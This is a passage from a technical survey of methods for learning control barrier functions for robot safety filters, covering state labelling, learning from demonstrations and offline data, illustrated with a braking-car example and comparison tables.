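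The function is still a valid CBF, and its gradient points towards a better policy. Its rate of change is $\dot V = -v + 0.4\,vu$, so braking harder increases that rate. A policy that always picks the control that raises $V$ fastest would brake fully, and its value function would be the correct one, $d - v^2/10$. The safety filter makes a smaller correction, because it changes the command only as much as the constraint requires. With $\alpha(V) = V$, it initially commands braking of 3.4 m/s² instead of 2.5, and the car reaches the wall at a little over 1 m/s instead of 3.7. The car still crashes, so this state keeps its false-unsafe label after a round of policy iteration.

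Short rollouts cause the opposite error. A car 10 m from the wall and moving at 12 m/s hits it after about 1.07 s, even under full braking. A one-second rollout ends with the car 0.5 m from the wall and still moving at 7 m/s. The worst margin it records is positive, so it labels the state safe. Rollouts of this length would mislabel about 58% of the unsafe states in the region as safe. To label them all correctly, a rollout has to last until the car stops, which takes 2.4 s from 12 m/s and 6 s from 30 m/s.

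The recursion can correct this because it includes the value of the last state. The true value at 0.5 m and 7 m/s is −4.4, so the label at 10 m also becomes −4.4, which is right. But this works only once the network is accurate at the last state.

### Searching the corners of the control set

*VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) addresses the false-unsafe error by searching for the best controls from each state instead of fixing a policy. The value of a state is the largest worst-case margin that any sequence of controls can maintain from it. Searching over every possible control value would take far too long, but if the allowed controls form a polytope, one of its vertices is always a best choice wherever the value function is smooth. Verifiers need to check only the vertices for the same reason.

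The program divides time into short steps and runs a beam search from each state it wants to label.

1. Simulate one step under every corner control.
2. Score each partial trajectory by its smallest margin so far, and keep the $B$ best.
3. Extend each of these by one step under every corner control, and repeat until the trajectories have $K$ steps. The best score is the label.

Six controls, each with its own minimum and maximum, have 64 combinations of extreme values, which allows about $10^{72}$ sequences of 40 steps. A beam search that keeps 800 sequences at each step simulates only about two million steps per state.

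The beam has to be wide enough to keep trajectories whose advantage shows up late. After the first simulated step, a car that brakes and a car that coasts have the same score because they are equally far from the wall and differ only in speed. A beam of one keeps one of them arbitrarily, and the same tie recurs at every later step. A beam of two keeps both, and one step later the car that braked has the larger margin.

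If the search misses the best sequence, the label is too low, which is conservative. If the horizon is too short, the label can be too high. Derajić and colleagues show this on an underwater vehicle with 12 state variables by changing the step length while keeping the number of steps at 40. With 0.02 s steps, the horizon was 0.8 s, shorter than the vehicle's braking time, and 3.9% of the states that the trained function classified as safe led to failure. With 0.1 s steps, this fell to 1.2%. With 0.4 s steps, it was 0.5%, but the simulation was so coarse that 7.0% of the states classified as unsafe were safe, compared with 2.2% at 0.1 s.

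The network's output is a non-negative amount that the program subtracts from $m$, so the learned safe set cannot include failure states. Besides the labels, training uses an equation that the true value function satisfies at every state:

$$\min\Big\{m(x) - V(x),\ \max_{u\,\in\,\text{corners of }U} \nabla V(x)\cdot(f(x)+g(x)u)\Big\} = 0.$$

Low constants satisfy this equation as well, and the labels are there to rule them out.

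Derajić and colleagues trained three versions on 15 systems. One had only the equation, and another had labels from MPPI, a planner that samples random control sequences from the whole control set and refines the best ones. The third had labels from the corner search. To test a trained function, they simulated the system under the corner control that raises the function fastest. The false-safe rate is the share of states called safe from which the system fails in this test, and the false-unsafe rate is the share of states called unsafe from which it survives. The table gives percentages, averaged over five training runs.

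| System | State variables | False-safe, no labels | False-safe, MPPI labels | False-safe, corner search | False-unsafe, corner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 100 (one run; four had empty safe sets) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Vertical drone | 2 | 36.8 | empty safe set | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Kinematic bicycle | 4 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 88.1 | empty safe set | 0.2 | 2.6 |
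| Relative unicycle | 5 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 13.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Landing rocket | 7 | 76.5 | 56.4 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Quadruped trunk | 9 | 100.0 | empty safe set | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Underwater vehicle | 12 | 22.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 10.1 |

On the other five systems, including three double integrators, all three versions had false-safe rates below 5%.

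On the landing rocket, the baseline without labels classified roughly 38% of the state space as safe and misclassified about three quarters of that region. The baseline with MPPI labels classified only about 5% as safe and misclassified more than half of that region. With labels from the corner search, the function classified about 24% as safe and misclassified about 1.2% of that region.

These rates reflect the controls chosen by the learned gradient as well as the quality of the labels. On the cart-pole, the version without labels has a false-safe rate of 88%. A grid solver, which can handle systems this small, shows that the learned safe set and the true one overlap by 65% (shared volume divided by their combined volume). At least 65% of the states the version calls safe must therefore be safe under the best control. Most of the failures in the test happen because the learned gradient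 picks the wrong control at a state that a better controller could save. This is a problem for a filter, which relies on the same gradient, but it is a different fault from a misplaced boundary. The grid comparison is better evidence for the corner search, and the overlap was above 93% on all seven systems where the comparison was possible.

Subtracting from $m$ also contributed to the success. When the network produced $V$ directly, with the same labels, the cart-pole's false-safe rate rose from 0.2% to 20%.

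### Growing a barrier that someone made by hand

VertexCBF labels states before training starts, whereas *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2022) collects simulated failures during training. It starts from a conservative barrier made by an engineer, and a network learns a correction to add to it. For the braking car, the starting barrier could be $d - v^2/4$, which is valid because it assumes braking at only 2 m/s², and the ideal correction would be $0.15v^2$.

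During training, the system runs under a filter that uses the current, partly trained function. This filter may be unsafe, so every few steps the program simulates ahead from the present state. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, the program stores the simulated data and a model predictive controller takes over, so the program gets unsafe examples without the system itself having to fail. When the system comes close to a constraint, the program also simulates the unfiltered controller, which generally violates the constraint and provides more unsafe examples.

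Safe examples may still outnumber unsafe ones, and a network trained mostly on safe states could learn to make every value positive. Dai and colleagues therefore penalise large corrections. The hand-made barrier is already negative on unsafe states, so a small correction is likely to keep it negative there.

The first test system is a point that must not exceed a speed of 3, with a hand-made barrier that limits it to 2. The point can always stop accelerating, so it can avoid failure from any state below the limit, and the unsafe set is the same as the failure set. The test therefore cannot show whether the method finds states that have not yet failed but inevitably will, like the car at 10 m. As with the rollout under half braking, a simulated failure under a half-trained filter does not prove that a state is one of these, because another controller might have avoided the failure.

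### Emergency manoeuvres in a learned model

These methods all assume that someone already has an accurate simulator. Vamsi and colleagues train one from recorded data, and so take on whatever errors it has. They then try 22 emergency manoeuvres in it from each state: three levels of braking combined with six steering rules, plus four swerves at full throttle. Each manoeuvre runs for 1.5 s, with delays in the steering and motor included. If $c_\mu(x)$ is the smallest clearance along manoeuvre $\mu$, the label is

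$$y = \tanh\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa}\max_{\mu} c_\mu(x)\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the scale. One successful manoeuvre is enough to make the label positive.

Adding manoeuvres can only turn unsafe labels into safe ones. The share of states outside the obstacle that were labelled unsafe fell from 6.5% with one manoeuvre to 2.6% with eighteen, and the last four manoeuvres made no difference. So about 60% of the unsafe labels from the single manoeuvre were wrong, which is good evidence that labels from one fixed policy can be far too cautious.

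Lengthening the horizon beyond 0.5 s did not change the labels either. Vamsi and colleagues say this is because every manoeuvre has stopped the car by then, which can hardly be true of a full-throttle swerve. They also describe the labelled safe set as an inner approximation of the true one. Testing only a limited library of manoeuvres can indeed label safe states as unsafe, but too short a horizon can label unsafe states as safe, as it did for the braking car. Their labels had at least stopped changing at horizons well below 1.5 s.

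Of the states outside the obstacle, 0.3% were labelled unsafe at speeds below 1 m/s and 4.4% at speeds above 4 m/s. At 5 m/s, the unsafe region extended about 1.5 m from the obstacle along the direction of approach.

To allow for errors in the trained network, the filter treats a state as safe only if $h \ge 0.2$. Raising the threshold from zero to 0.2 reduced the share of held-out unsafe states that the obstacle network classified as safe from 1.7% to zero. This is a share of the unsafe states, whereas Derajić and colleagues report a share of the states classified as safe. The held-out labels come from the same learned simulator, so this check cannot reveal mistakes in the labels.

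In simulated races at 4 m/s on 200 new track layouts, an MPPI planner alone crashed or left the track 12 times. With the filter, it never crashed or left the track, finished 169 races instead of 168, and stalled 31 times instead of 20. Vamsi and colleagues did not race a filter trained on geometric labels, so the result is stronger evidence for the whole system than for its labelling method. They also report that at 6 m/s the front tyres saturate, the effect of steering on the wall barrier changes sign, and the filter steers the car into the wall.

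### Passing safety values back through a log

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn the barrier from a log of past runs, without simulating anything. Each entry in the log is a state $x$, the control applied there and the next state $x'$. They also assume a known margin $m$. The training target for $x$ is

$$(1-\gamma)\,m(x) + \gamma \min\{m(x),\,B(x')\},$$

where $B$ is the current network and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This is a discounted, one-step version of the recursion that So and colleagues use. Over many updates, a low margin at one state lowers the values of the states that led to it.

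If the network averaged its targets, it would learn the value of the mix of controls in the log. Suppose half the recorded drivers at some state braked, reaching states of value 1, and half coasted, reaching states of value −3. The average is −1, which falsely labels the state unsafe, because a driver there can choose to brake. Taking the maximum would give the best value, 1, but it makes training sensitive to a single lucky or noisy entry. Tayal and colleagues compromise with the expectile loss, which weights errors by $\tau$ when the target is above the estimate and by $1-\tau$ when it is below. With $\tau = 0.9$, the estimate in this example is 0.6. On a simulated hopping robot, raising $\tau$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the average safety cost from 0 to 0.27, which is consistent with greater sensitivity to lucky entries.

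Each update uses only one step, so the log does not need to contain a complete run of good driving. The method can combine a second of hard braking from one driver with a second from another. It needs no dynamics model to train the barrier, but its online filter does, and Tayal and colleagues learn that model from the same log.

For a vehicle that drives at constant speed and steers round an obstacle, 98.3% of test episodes were safe, compared with 92.5% for barriers trained with the method of Robey and colleagues and 92.9% for those trained with the method of Castañeda and colleagues. For a boat drifting in a river, 97.6% of episodes were safe, compared with 88.4% for the best alternative.

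The vehicle's log helps explain these results. Tayal and colleagues generated it from 1,500 starting states spread uniformly over the whole space, including the obstacle, which covers about 3% of the area. About 47 runs would therefore have started inside the obstacle, and others would have driven into it. Robey and colleagues designed their method for demonstrations without failures, as did Castañeda and colleagues, so the comparison does not show which method would do best on failure-free data. Tayal and colleagues report no test on a log that stays far from failure.

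Suppose the margin is at least $c > 0$ at every recorded state, every next state is also in the log, and the network fits its targets exactly. Let $b$ be the lowest value the network gives to any recorded state. Every target is then at least $(1-\gamma)c + \gamma\min\{c,b\}$. If $b$ were less than $c$, we would have $b \ge (1-\gamma)c + \gamma b$, which implies $b \ge c$, a contradiction. So the learned function is at least $c$ at every recorded state, and no training target is negative.

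For example, if every recorded driver brakes gently and stops 5 m from the wall, the worst future margin from every recorded state is 5 m. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, all the targets approach 5, and the constant function $B = 5$ fits them. A filter using this function never intervenes. A real network might output a different value 10 m from the wall at 12 m/s, but the log doesn't determine that value.

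Adding examples from the failure set would not determine the sign of $B$ there, because no recorded transition connects those states to the failure set. Adding a recorded crash would not be enough either, because the recursion gives negative values to every state leading up to it, including those from which the driver could still have stopped. To place the boundary at 14.4 m, the log must also include drivers braking hard from about that distance, which careful drivers never do.

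## Making unsafe examples from safe demonstrations alone

A log of careful driving does not show where the boundary between safe and unsafe states lies, but a safety filter can work without it. The filter only needs a set of safe states that the controls can keep the machine inside. It could therefore treat every state unlike the recorded ones as forbidden, even though many of those unfamiliar states may be safe.

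The best argument for learning without recorded failures is that every safe demonstration includes a control that worked at the state where the expert used it, which is the kind of evidence an invariant set requires. Safe data cannot show which states lead unavoidably to failure, but learning from it doesn't require anyone to crash a car or write a formula for tailgating. Such data is also easy to obtain. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* that almost every car manufacturer records its test drives.

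### An artificial layer around the data

Robey and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem for systems with known dynamics. Their method has four steps.

1. Put a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every expert state. The union of the balls, without its outer edge, is the region $D$. The radius has to be small enough that $D$ contains no failure states.
2. Surround $D$ with a layer $N$ of fixed width.
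3. Sample the layer so densely that every point in it is within $\bar\varepsilon$ of a sample, and label all the samples unsafe.
4. Train $h$ to be at least $\gamma_s$ on the expert states and at most $-\gamma_u$ on the layer samples. On the expert states it must also satisfy the derivative condition, with a margin $\gamma_d$, under the control the expert used.

The layer can be sampled on a grid or at random, because no one needs to know which control to apply there. If $h$ is negative throughout the layer, the safe set inside $D$ ends before the layer begins. The machine moves continuously, so it cannot jump across the layer, and the values of $h$ further out do not matter.

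Training only makes $h$ negative at the samples, and Proposition 3.1 extends this to the whole layer. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant for $h$, and suppose that $h(x_i) \le -\gamma_u$ at every layer sample $x_i$ and that $L\bar\varepsilon < \gamma_u$. Take any point $x$ in the layer and let $x_i$ be its nearest sample, which is at most $\bar\varepsilon$ away. Then

$$h(x) \;\le\; h(x_i) + L\,\|x - x_i\| \;\le\; -\gamma_u + L\bar\varepsilon \;<\; 0 .$$

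If $h$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the unsafe margin is 0.1, every point of the layer must be less than 0.05 from a sample to guarantee that $h$ is negative there. At a point 0.04 from its nearest sample, $h$ is at most $-0.1 + 0.08 = -0.02$. At 0.06, the bound is $+0.02$, so $h$ could be positive there even if every sample meets the margin.

The derivative condition extends from the expert states to the rest of $D$ in the same way. Let $q_i(x)$ be the value of $\dot h + \alpha(h)$ at $x$ under the control $u_i$ that the expert applied at $x_i$. If $q_i(x_i) \ge \gamma_d$ and $q_i$ cannot change by more than $\gamma_d$ over a distance $\varepsilon$, then $u_i$ satisfies the condition everywhere in the ball around $x_i$. Every state in $D$ therefore has at least one control that satisfies it. If the method's own false labels leave a set with no valid CBF, these requirements also make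 the attempt fail visibly instead of producing a bad certificate.

The theorem requires dense samples, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The kind of demonstration also matters, because a larger margin $\gamma_d$ is easier to achieve when the expert's controls push the machine firmly back from the edge. Robey and colleagues therefore advise experts to demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set, which a driver who never gets close to it has little occasion to do.

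### Why the margins conflict

An expert state at the edge of the data is at most $\varepsilon + \bar\varepsilon$ from some layer sample. Over that distance $h$ has to fall from $\gamma_s$ to $-\gamma_u$, so

$$L \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma_s + \gamma_u}{\varepsilon + \bar\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{while Proposition 3.1 requires}\qquad L < \frac{\gamma_u}{\bar\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose both margins are 0.1 and both spacings are 0.04. The function $h$ must fall by 0.2 over a distance of 0.08, so its slope must be at least 2.5, but the proposition requires a slope below 2.5. Raising the unsafe margin to 0.2 avoids this limit but increases the required slope to at least 3.75. At that slope, a value of 0.1 at an expert state guarantees that $h$ is non-negative only within 0.027 of that state, which is less than the radius of the ball.

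No choice of margins makes $h$ non-negative on all of $D$. If $h$ were non-negative on all of $D$, then by continuity it would also be non-negative on the edge of $D$, but the edge belongs to the layer, where $h$ must be negative.

Robey and colleagues relax the requirement on the safe side by demanding the safe margin only at expert states that are at least $(\gamma_s + \gamma_u)/L$ from every layer sample. With a Lipschitz constant of 2 and both margins at 0.1, this distance is 0.1. The expert states nearer the layer form a buffer in which $h$ can fall gradually. These states must still satisfy the derivative condition, but $h$ may have either sign there. The learned safe set then contains the balls around the remaining expert states and lies inside $D$, but it may leave out states that the expert visited safely.

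### A ring in the plane and two aircraft

The first of their three studies is a system with two state variables that may go anywhere with $x_1 \le 1$ and $x_2 \le 1$. The expert circles the origin at radii between 0.27 and 0.33, and further demonstrations approach these circles from inside and outside. The unsafe samples lie on two circles, at radii 0.1 and 0.5. With $\bar\varepsilon = 0.033$ and an unsafe margin of 0.3, Proposition 3.1 allows slopes up to 9. Robey and colleagues checked every condition of the theorem at the samples, and all of them held. (They took the size of the gradient at each sample as the Lipschitz constant, which is an estimate and not a strict bound over the surrounding ball.)

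The learned safe set is a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.40, which covers roughly half the area of $D$. Its outer boundary is far inside the real limits at 1, and it excludes the origin, which is safe. In simulation, trajectories that started well outside $D$ also converged to the ring, which the theorem does not guarantee.

A region such as the hole in the middle needs no unsafe labels if every path from it to a failure passes through the learned safe set. For example, the driver who approaches the wall at 12 m/s and brakes gently from 36 m is never 60 m away at 5 m/s, so that state is missing from the recording and a layer around the data could label it unsafe. But a car that starts there and can only brake has to cross the driver's braking curve before it reaches the wall, and the filter can take over at that point.

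The other two studies involve two aircraft, with six state variables in total, that must stay at least 0.5 units apart. In one, the expert was a planner that used a hand-derived barrier and started from 400 random positions. In the other, people steered both aircraft in a browser game. Robey and colleagues then started the aircraft facing each other across a circle, so that they would have collided under the unfiltered controllers. For every starting position, the barrier learned from either set of demonstrations kept them apart.

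The human data worked as well as the planner's here. But the unsafe examples in both aircraft studies came from the known collision zone, which is every state with the aircraft within 0.55 units of each other. The experiments therefore support learning from safe controls together with a stated failure set. The ring is the only case where Robey and colleagues tested the artificial layer or verified the theorem's conditions.

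### Finding the edge by counting neighbours

Sampling a thin layer around an irregular cloud of points is hard in many dimensions. In the 2021 follow-up, Lindemann and colleagues instead relabel some of the expert's own states as unsafe. They choose states at the edge of the data, which they identify by counting.

For each state, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours. It then counts each state's reverse nearest neighbours, which are the other states that have it among their own $k$ nearest. States at the edge tend to have few. For example, with five points at positions 1 to 5 on a line and $k = 2$, the point at 3 is among the two nearest neighbours of all four others, while the point at 1 is among those of only the point at 2. The counts are 1, 2, 4, 2 and 1, so a threshold of 1 selects the two ends.

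Lindemann and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane. An ordinary controller with perfect knowledge of the car's state supplied the demonstrations by driving safely through a left turn. With $k = 200$, they chose the threshold so that 40% of these safe states became unsafe examples.

The learned controller kept the car in its lane on the course that supplied the data, but one run on a new course ended in a collision. In a second version, an image-recognition network used dashboard camera images to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre. The controller then deviated further from the expert's performance, unsurprisingly, since the expert did not have to rely on the camera. The follow-up also extends the theorem to cover bounded errors in the model and the sensors. In practice, though, Lindemann and colleagues only ask that the conditions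 hold "satisfactorily", and they accept that meeting all of them may be impossible. To estimate $\bar\varepsilon$, they suggest the maximum or the average distance from a data point to the nearest unsafe one, but the average is not enough for Proposition 3.1, which requires a sample near every point.

The counting procedure compares every state with every other by building an $n \times n$ matrix of distances for $n$ states. A hundred thousand states, or about 83 minutes of driving recorded 20 times a second, produce ten billion entries, which take up 40 GB at four bytes each. Processing the matrix in blocks would save memory, but ten times as much data would still require a hundred times as many distances.

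More data would not solve the main problem, because the demonstrations may not reach the boundary of the safe region. At 12 m/s, the gentle driver's data ends 36 m from the wall, but the true boundary is at 14.4 m. The count also depends on how densely the expert visited each area. Suppose seven recorded states lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 1.8, 1.9 and 2. With $k = 2$, the state at 1 becomes an unsafe example because no other state has it among its nearest neighbours, even though it is in the middle of the data. Yang and Sibai saw a mistake of this kind on an inverted pendulum, where the procedure labelled states near the balanced position as unsafe, although that position is the goal.

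The procedure can also make the opposite error. If cars pass close by a thin post on both sides, the gap they leave around it may be no wider than the ordinary gaps between recorded positions. The procedure would then find no edge there and would include the post in the safe set.

### Paths the expert declined

A state may be missing from the data because it is dangerous or because the expert had no reason to go there. Telling these cases apart requires some information about what the expert wanted.

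*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the expert minimises a known cost, such as path length. If the expert did not take an available lower-cost path, at least one state on that path was probably forbidden. For example, suppose a robot makes a 12 m detour between two points 10 m apart, and the straight path crosses cells A, B and C. At least one of these cells must be forbidden, but we cannot tell which from this demonstration alone. If a second demonstration passes through A and C, the forbidden cell is B.

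Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe the method as dividing the state space into cells and labelling each one safe or unsafe. They consider this impractical when there are many state variables. The inference can also be wrong if the assumed cost is wrong. If the program assumes that drivers minimise travel time, it will classify the shorter braking distances that the gentle driver avoided as forbidden, when the driver only wanted a comfortable ride.

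### Inverse constraint learning

Inverse constraint learning also searches for the tempting behaviour, but by training rather than by listing more efficient paths. It alternates between training a learner to pursue the expert's goal as well as the current constraint allows and training a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. States that the learner visits and the expert avoids are added to the constraint.

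Yang and Sibai apply this to CBFs. They assume known dynamics and a reference controller that performs the task without accounting for safety. They also assume that the expert follows this controller except where safety requires deviating from it.

1. Start with a constraint function $c$ that forbids nothing.
2. Simulate a policy that follows the reference controller as closely as $c$ allows, and collect the states it visits.
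3. Train $c$ towards 1 on those states and towards −1 on the expert's states. Return to step 2 until $c$ settles.
4. Run the reference controller in simulation with no filter. Label each state it visits unsafe if $c$ is at or above a threshold $\delta$, and train the CBF on these labels with the usual three-part loss.

Step 4 supplies the unsafe examples that the demonstrations lack. The expert never fails, but the reference controller fails freely in simulation, and the learned constraint labels the results, so nobody has to specify the failure set.

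Yang and Sibai also tried training the CBF on the states collected in step 2 over all the rounds. On a simple robot that has to drive round an obstacle, this raised the collision rate from zero to 2.2% and lowered the success rate from 80.6% to 78.6%. They suggest that the early rounds used an inaccurate constraint, so their states differ from those the filter is later applied to. Using only the final round would bring back the original problem, because by then the policy avoids most unsafe states. The test covers one easy task and the differences are small, but it supports collecting training data with a controller that takes risks.

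### What the learned constraint represents

Qadri and colleagues argue that inverse constraint learning recovers the whole unsafe set, not just the failure set. For the braking car, this would include the wall and the states from which the car can no longer avoid hitting it.

The first part of the argument is short. Compare an expert who has orders not to hit the wall with one who has orders never to enter a state from which the car cannot stop. The second obviously never hits the wall. The first never enters a doomed state either, because doing so would lead to a crash. The same policies are therefore open to both, and the best policy for one is the best for the other. Safe demonstrations cannot distinguish the two sets of orders. (The recording has to be long enough. An expert who only has to survive the next half second could finish at 10 m and 12 m/s without having hit anything.)

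The second part shows that, of the two sets, the algorithm finds the unsafe set, which contains the states from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose the expert acts partly at random, so that it sometimes visits every state from which it can still avoid failure. A learner with no constraint visits those states and the unsafe ones as well. An ideal classifier's score for a state depends on how often the learner visits it relative to the expert, so the score becomes infinite exactly on the unsafe states, which the learner visits and the expert never does. One exact round of the algorithm is therefore enough to find them.

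In principle, this is very useful for learning a CBF, because ideal inverse constraint learning correctly labels the car at 10 m that can no longer avoid a crash as unsafe, without a stated failure set or a recorded crash.

The learned constraint may not transfer to a different machine, because it depends on the dynamics of the one that produced the demonstrations. For example, a lorry that can brake at only 2.5 m/s² needs 28.8 m to stop from 12 m/s, but a constraint learned from the car would classify 20 m as enough.

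The theorem also assumes that the expert explores everything that is safe, which real drivers don't do. The classifier would treat the safe distances that the gentle driver never uses as forbidden. Yang and Sibai acknowledge that the learned constraint becomes too large whenever the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety. The classifier's output is a guess in regions that neither the expert nor the learner visits, because it has no data there.

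### How close the inferred labels come to true ones

To measure the quality of the labels, Yang and Sibai trained another CBF on the same simulated states with labels from the barrier that had produced the demonstrations. They also trained one with the edge-detection method of Lindemann and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that collided, then the percentage that reached the goal.

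| Task | State variables | Edge detection | Inverse constraint learning | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 2 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 3 | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

Inverse constraint learning performs far better than edge detection on three of the four tasks. On the first, edge detection avoids every collision but rarely lets the robot reach its goal. However, edge detection had no access to a reference controller, so part of inverse constraint learning's advantage comes from that extra information rather than from better use of the demonstrations.

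On the quadrotor, Yang and Sibai's collision rate is more than ten times the rate with true labels, although their description of the two sets of results as comparable is fair for the pendulum. Roughly half of this gap arises because, to save time, they trained the CBF only in the last round and until then chose controls by searching a coarse grid. When they trained the CBF in every round, which took about 25% longer, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with true labels. For the car and the quadrotor, the "true" labels come from another neural CBF, so they are also approximate.

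The results also depend strongly on the threshold $\delta$, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task. They recommend trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. Choosing by collision rate requires someone to recognise a collision, which is easy when a quadrotor hits the ground but harder for tailgating, one of the tasks that motivated the method.

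### Learning from the robot's own behaviour

*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) uses demonstrations that consist only of positions, and requires neither the reference controller nor the expert's recorded controls. A robot learns to imitate the demonstrations while a network learns the barrier, and each round of training provides data for both.

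In every round the robot acts, and the network learns to make $h$ positive on the expert's states and negative on the robot's own. For two consecutive states $s$ and $s'$, it also computes

$$q(s, s') = h(s') - h(s) + \alpha(h(s)),$$

which is non-negative when the step satisfies the discrete-time version of the derivative condition. Training raises $q$ on the expert's steps and lowers it on the robot's, and the robot then changes its behaviour to make $q$ larger. A further penalty keeps the slope of $q$ close to 1, for much the same reason that Robey and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant.

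The states the robot visits serve as the unsafe examples, whether or not they are dangerous. This is a reasonable simplification early in training, when the robot often does things the expert would not. Later the robot behaves like the expert, so similar states receive both safe and unsafe labels.

The experiments added the barrier to existing imitation methods. In a simulated maze with a wall that was absent in training, GAIL, which trains a policy network, collided in 20.5% of runs without the barrier, and MPAIL, which plans ahead, collided in 12.3%. Adding the barrier eliminated collisions for both. A third method, AIRL, had no collisions even without the barrier.

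Tests on a small real car covered four arrangements of obstacles, with 20 trials for each method.

| Method | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 10 | 0 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0 | 1 |
| MPAIL | 6 | 0 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0 | 13 |

The result for the planner is more convincing, because a car that almost never reaches its goal may avoid obstacles without a good barrier. But 20 trials with no collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

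The car also did not have to infer the obstacles from the demonstrations, because the barrier network receives both the robot's position and a signal indicating whether an obstacle occupies that spot. The network only has to learn that occupied spots are bad, and a map of a new room then shows where they are. This explains how a barrier learned from demonstrations in an empty room could recognise obstacles, but it means that someone has in effect supplied the failure set.

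The robot also keeps colliding in simulation during training, although less often over time, and the real car drives only afterwards. The network's inputs do not include speed, so it must give the same value to a car 10 m from a wall whether the car is parked or approaching at 12 m/s. This may matter little for a small, slow car, but a faster one needs to account for its stopping distance, which such a network could not represent with any amount of demonstration data.

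## Treating states the data does not cover as unsafe

A neural network's output is unreliable far from its training data, so a safety filter that depends on it may approve an unsafe command. Some researchers conclude that the filter should keep the machine away from unfamiliar states, whether or not they are dangerous. The artificial layer that Robey and colleagues put around their demonstrations has a similar effect, but they added it to mark the edge of a set they wanted to prove invariant.

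Castañeda and colleagues apply this idea to robots that steer by camera images, where the state variables may be unknown and nobody can write the failure set as a formula over pixels. Their method requires only safe demonstrations, and the demonstrator decides what counts as safe. The recordings must not include any state from which failure is unavoidable, even if the robot has not yet failed.

### Unlikely actions, one step ahead

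They call the result an in-distribution barrier function. The unsafe examples come from actions that the demonstrator would probably not have taken.

1. Train a cloned policy, a network that gives a probability density over the demonstrator's actions at each state.
2. At each recorded state, draw random actions and look up their densities.
3. If an action's density is below a threshold, simulate that action for one time step and label the resulting state unsafe.
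4. Train $h$ on the recorded and generated states with the usual three-part loss.

Simulating only one step keeps the generated states close to the recorded ones, so the network has to learn a boundary that fits tightly around the data. The idea comes from contrastive learning, in which a network learns what real data looks like by telling it apart from artificial examples.

Suppose the recording of the braking car shows the gentle driver approaching at 12 m/s and starting to brake 36 m from the wall. A tenth of a second later, the car is 34.8 m away and moving at 11.8 m/s. Coasting would have been unlikely, so the program labels the state it would have led to, 34.8 m at 12 m/s, as unsafe, although the car needs only 14.4 m to stop. Full braking would also have been unlikely, so the program labels the resulting state, 34.8 m at 11.5 m/s, as unsafe too. A filter that fits this label will resist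 hard braking.

To work from images, Castañeda and colleagues train an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers, and a control-affine model that predicts how those numbers change. They test the filter in two simulations. In the first, a round robot crosses a 10 m room with a square obstacle in the middle, and the unfiltered controller steers it straight toward its goal. In the second, a car has to follow a corridor with four right-angle turns, but the unfiltered controller only drives it forward.

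They compared the barrier with two simpler filters. One picks the action closest to the command among those that are likely enough under the cloned policy. The other picks the closest action for which several independently trained dynamics models make similar predictions. The table shows the percentage of time spent in collision (in the room, this includes time with the robot's centre outside the limits) and, after the slash, the total squared change to the commands. For the simpler filters, it shows results at the threshold with the fewest collisions.

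| Filter | Room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72 / 0 | 81.00 / 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.28 / 109 | 1.56 / 278 |
| Likely actions only | 2.48 / 189 | 8.78 / 751 |
| Agreement between models | 42.88 / 53 | 78.60 / 43 |

The barrier has fewer collisions than the likely-action filter and changes the commands much less, even though it uses only images and the likely-action filter uses the true state. The derivative condition adds information about whether the system can stay near the data after an action, which a density over single actions lacks. However, both simpler filters pass the original command through unchanged when none of 200 sampled actions qualifies, so a better fallback might have reduced their collisions.

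Castañeda and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee invariance. Training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points, so in theory the system can still leave the region the data covers.

### Spreading a few labels to unlabelled data

Many logs include failures, but the states before a crash are hard to label because the driver could still have stopped in time from some of them. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) label the collision itself unsafe and the states in collision-free runs safe. They leave the nine time steps before each collision unlabelled at first, then use the partly trained barrier to label them.

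An unlabelled state is safe if some control leads from it into a set that the system can stay in. Yu and colleagues test for this by checking whether any control leads to a state that is in-distribution and where the learned $h$ is positive. Checking $h > 0$ would be enough if $h$ were a valid CBF, but the states reachable from an unfamiliar state are often unfamiliar too, and $h$ may be wrong there.

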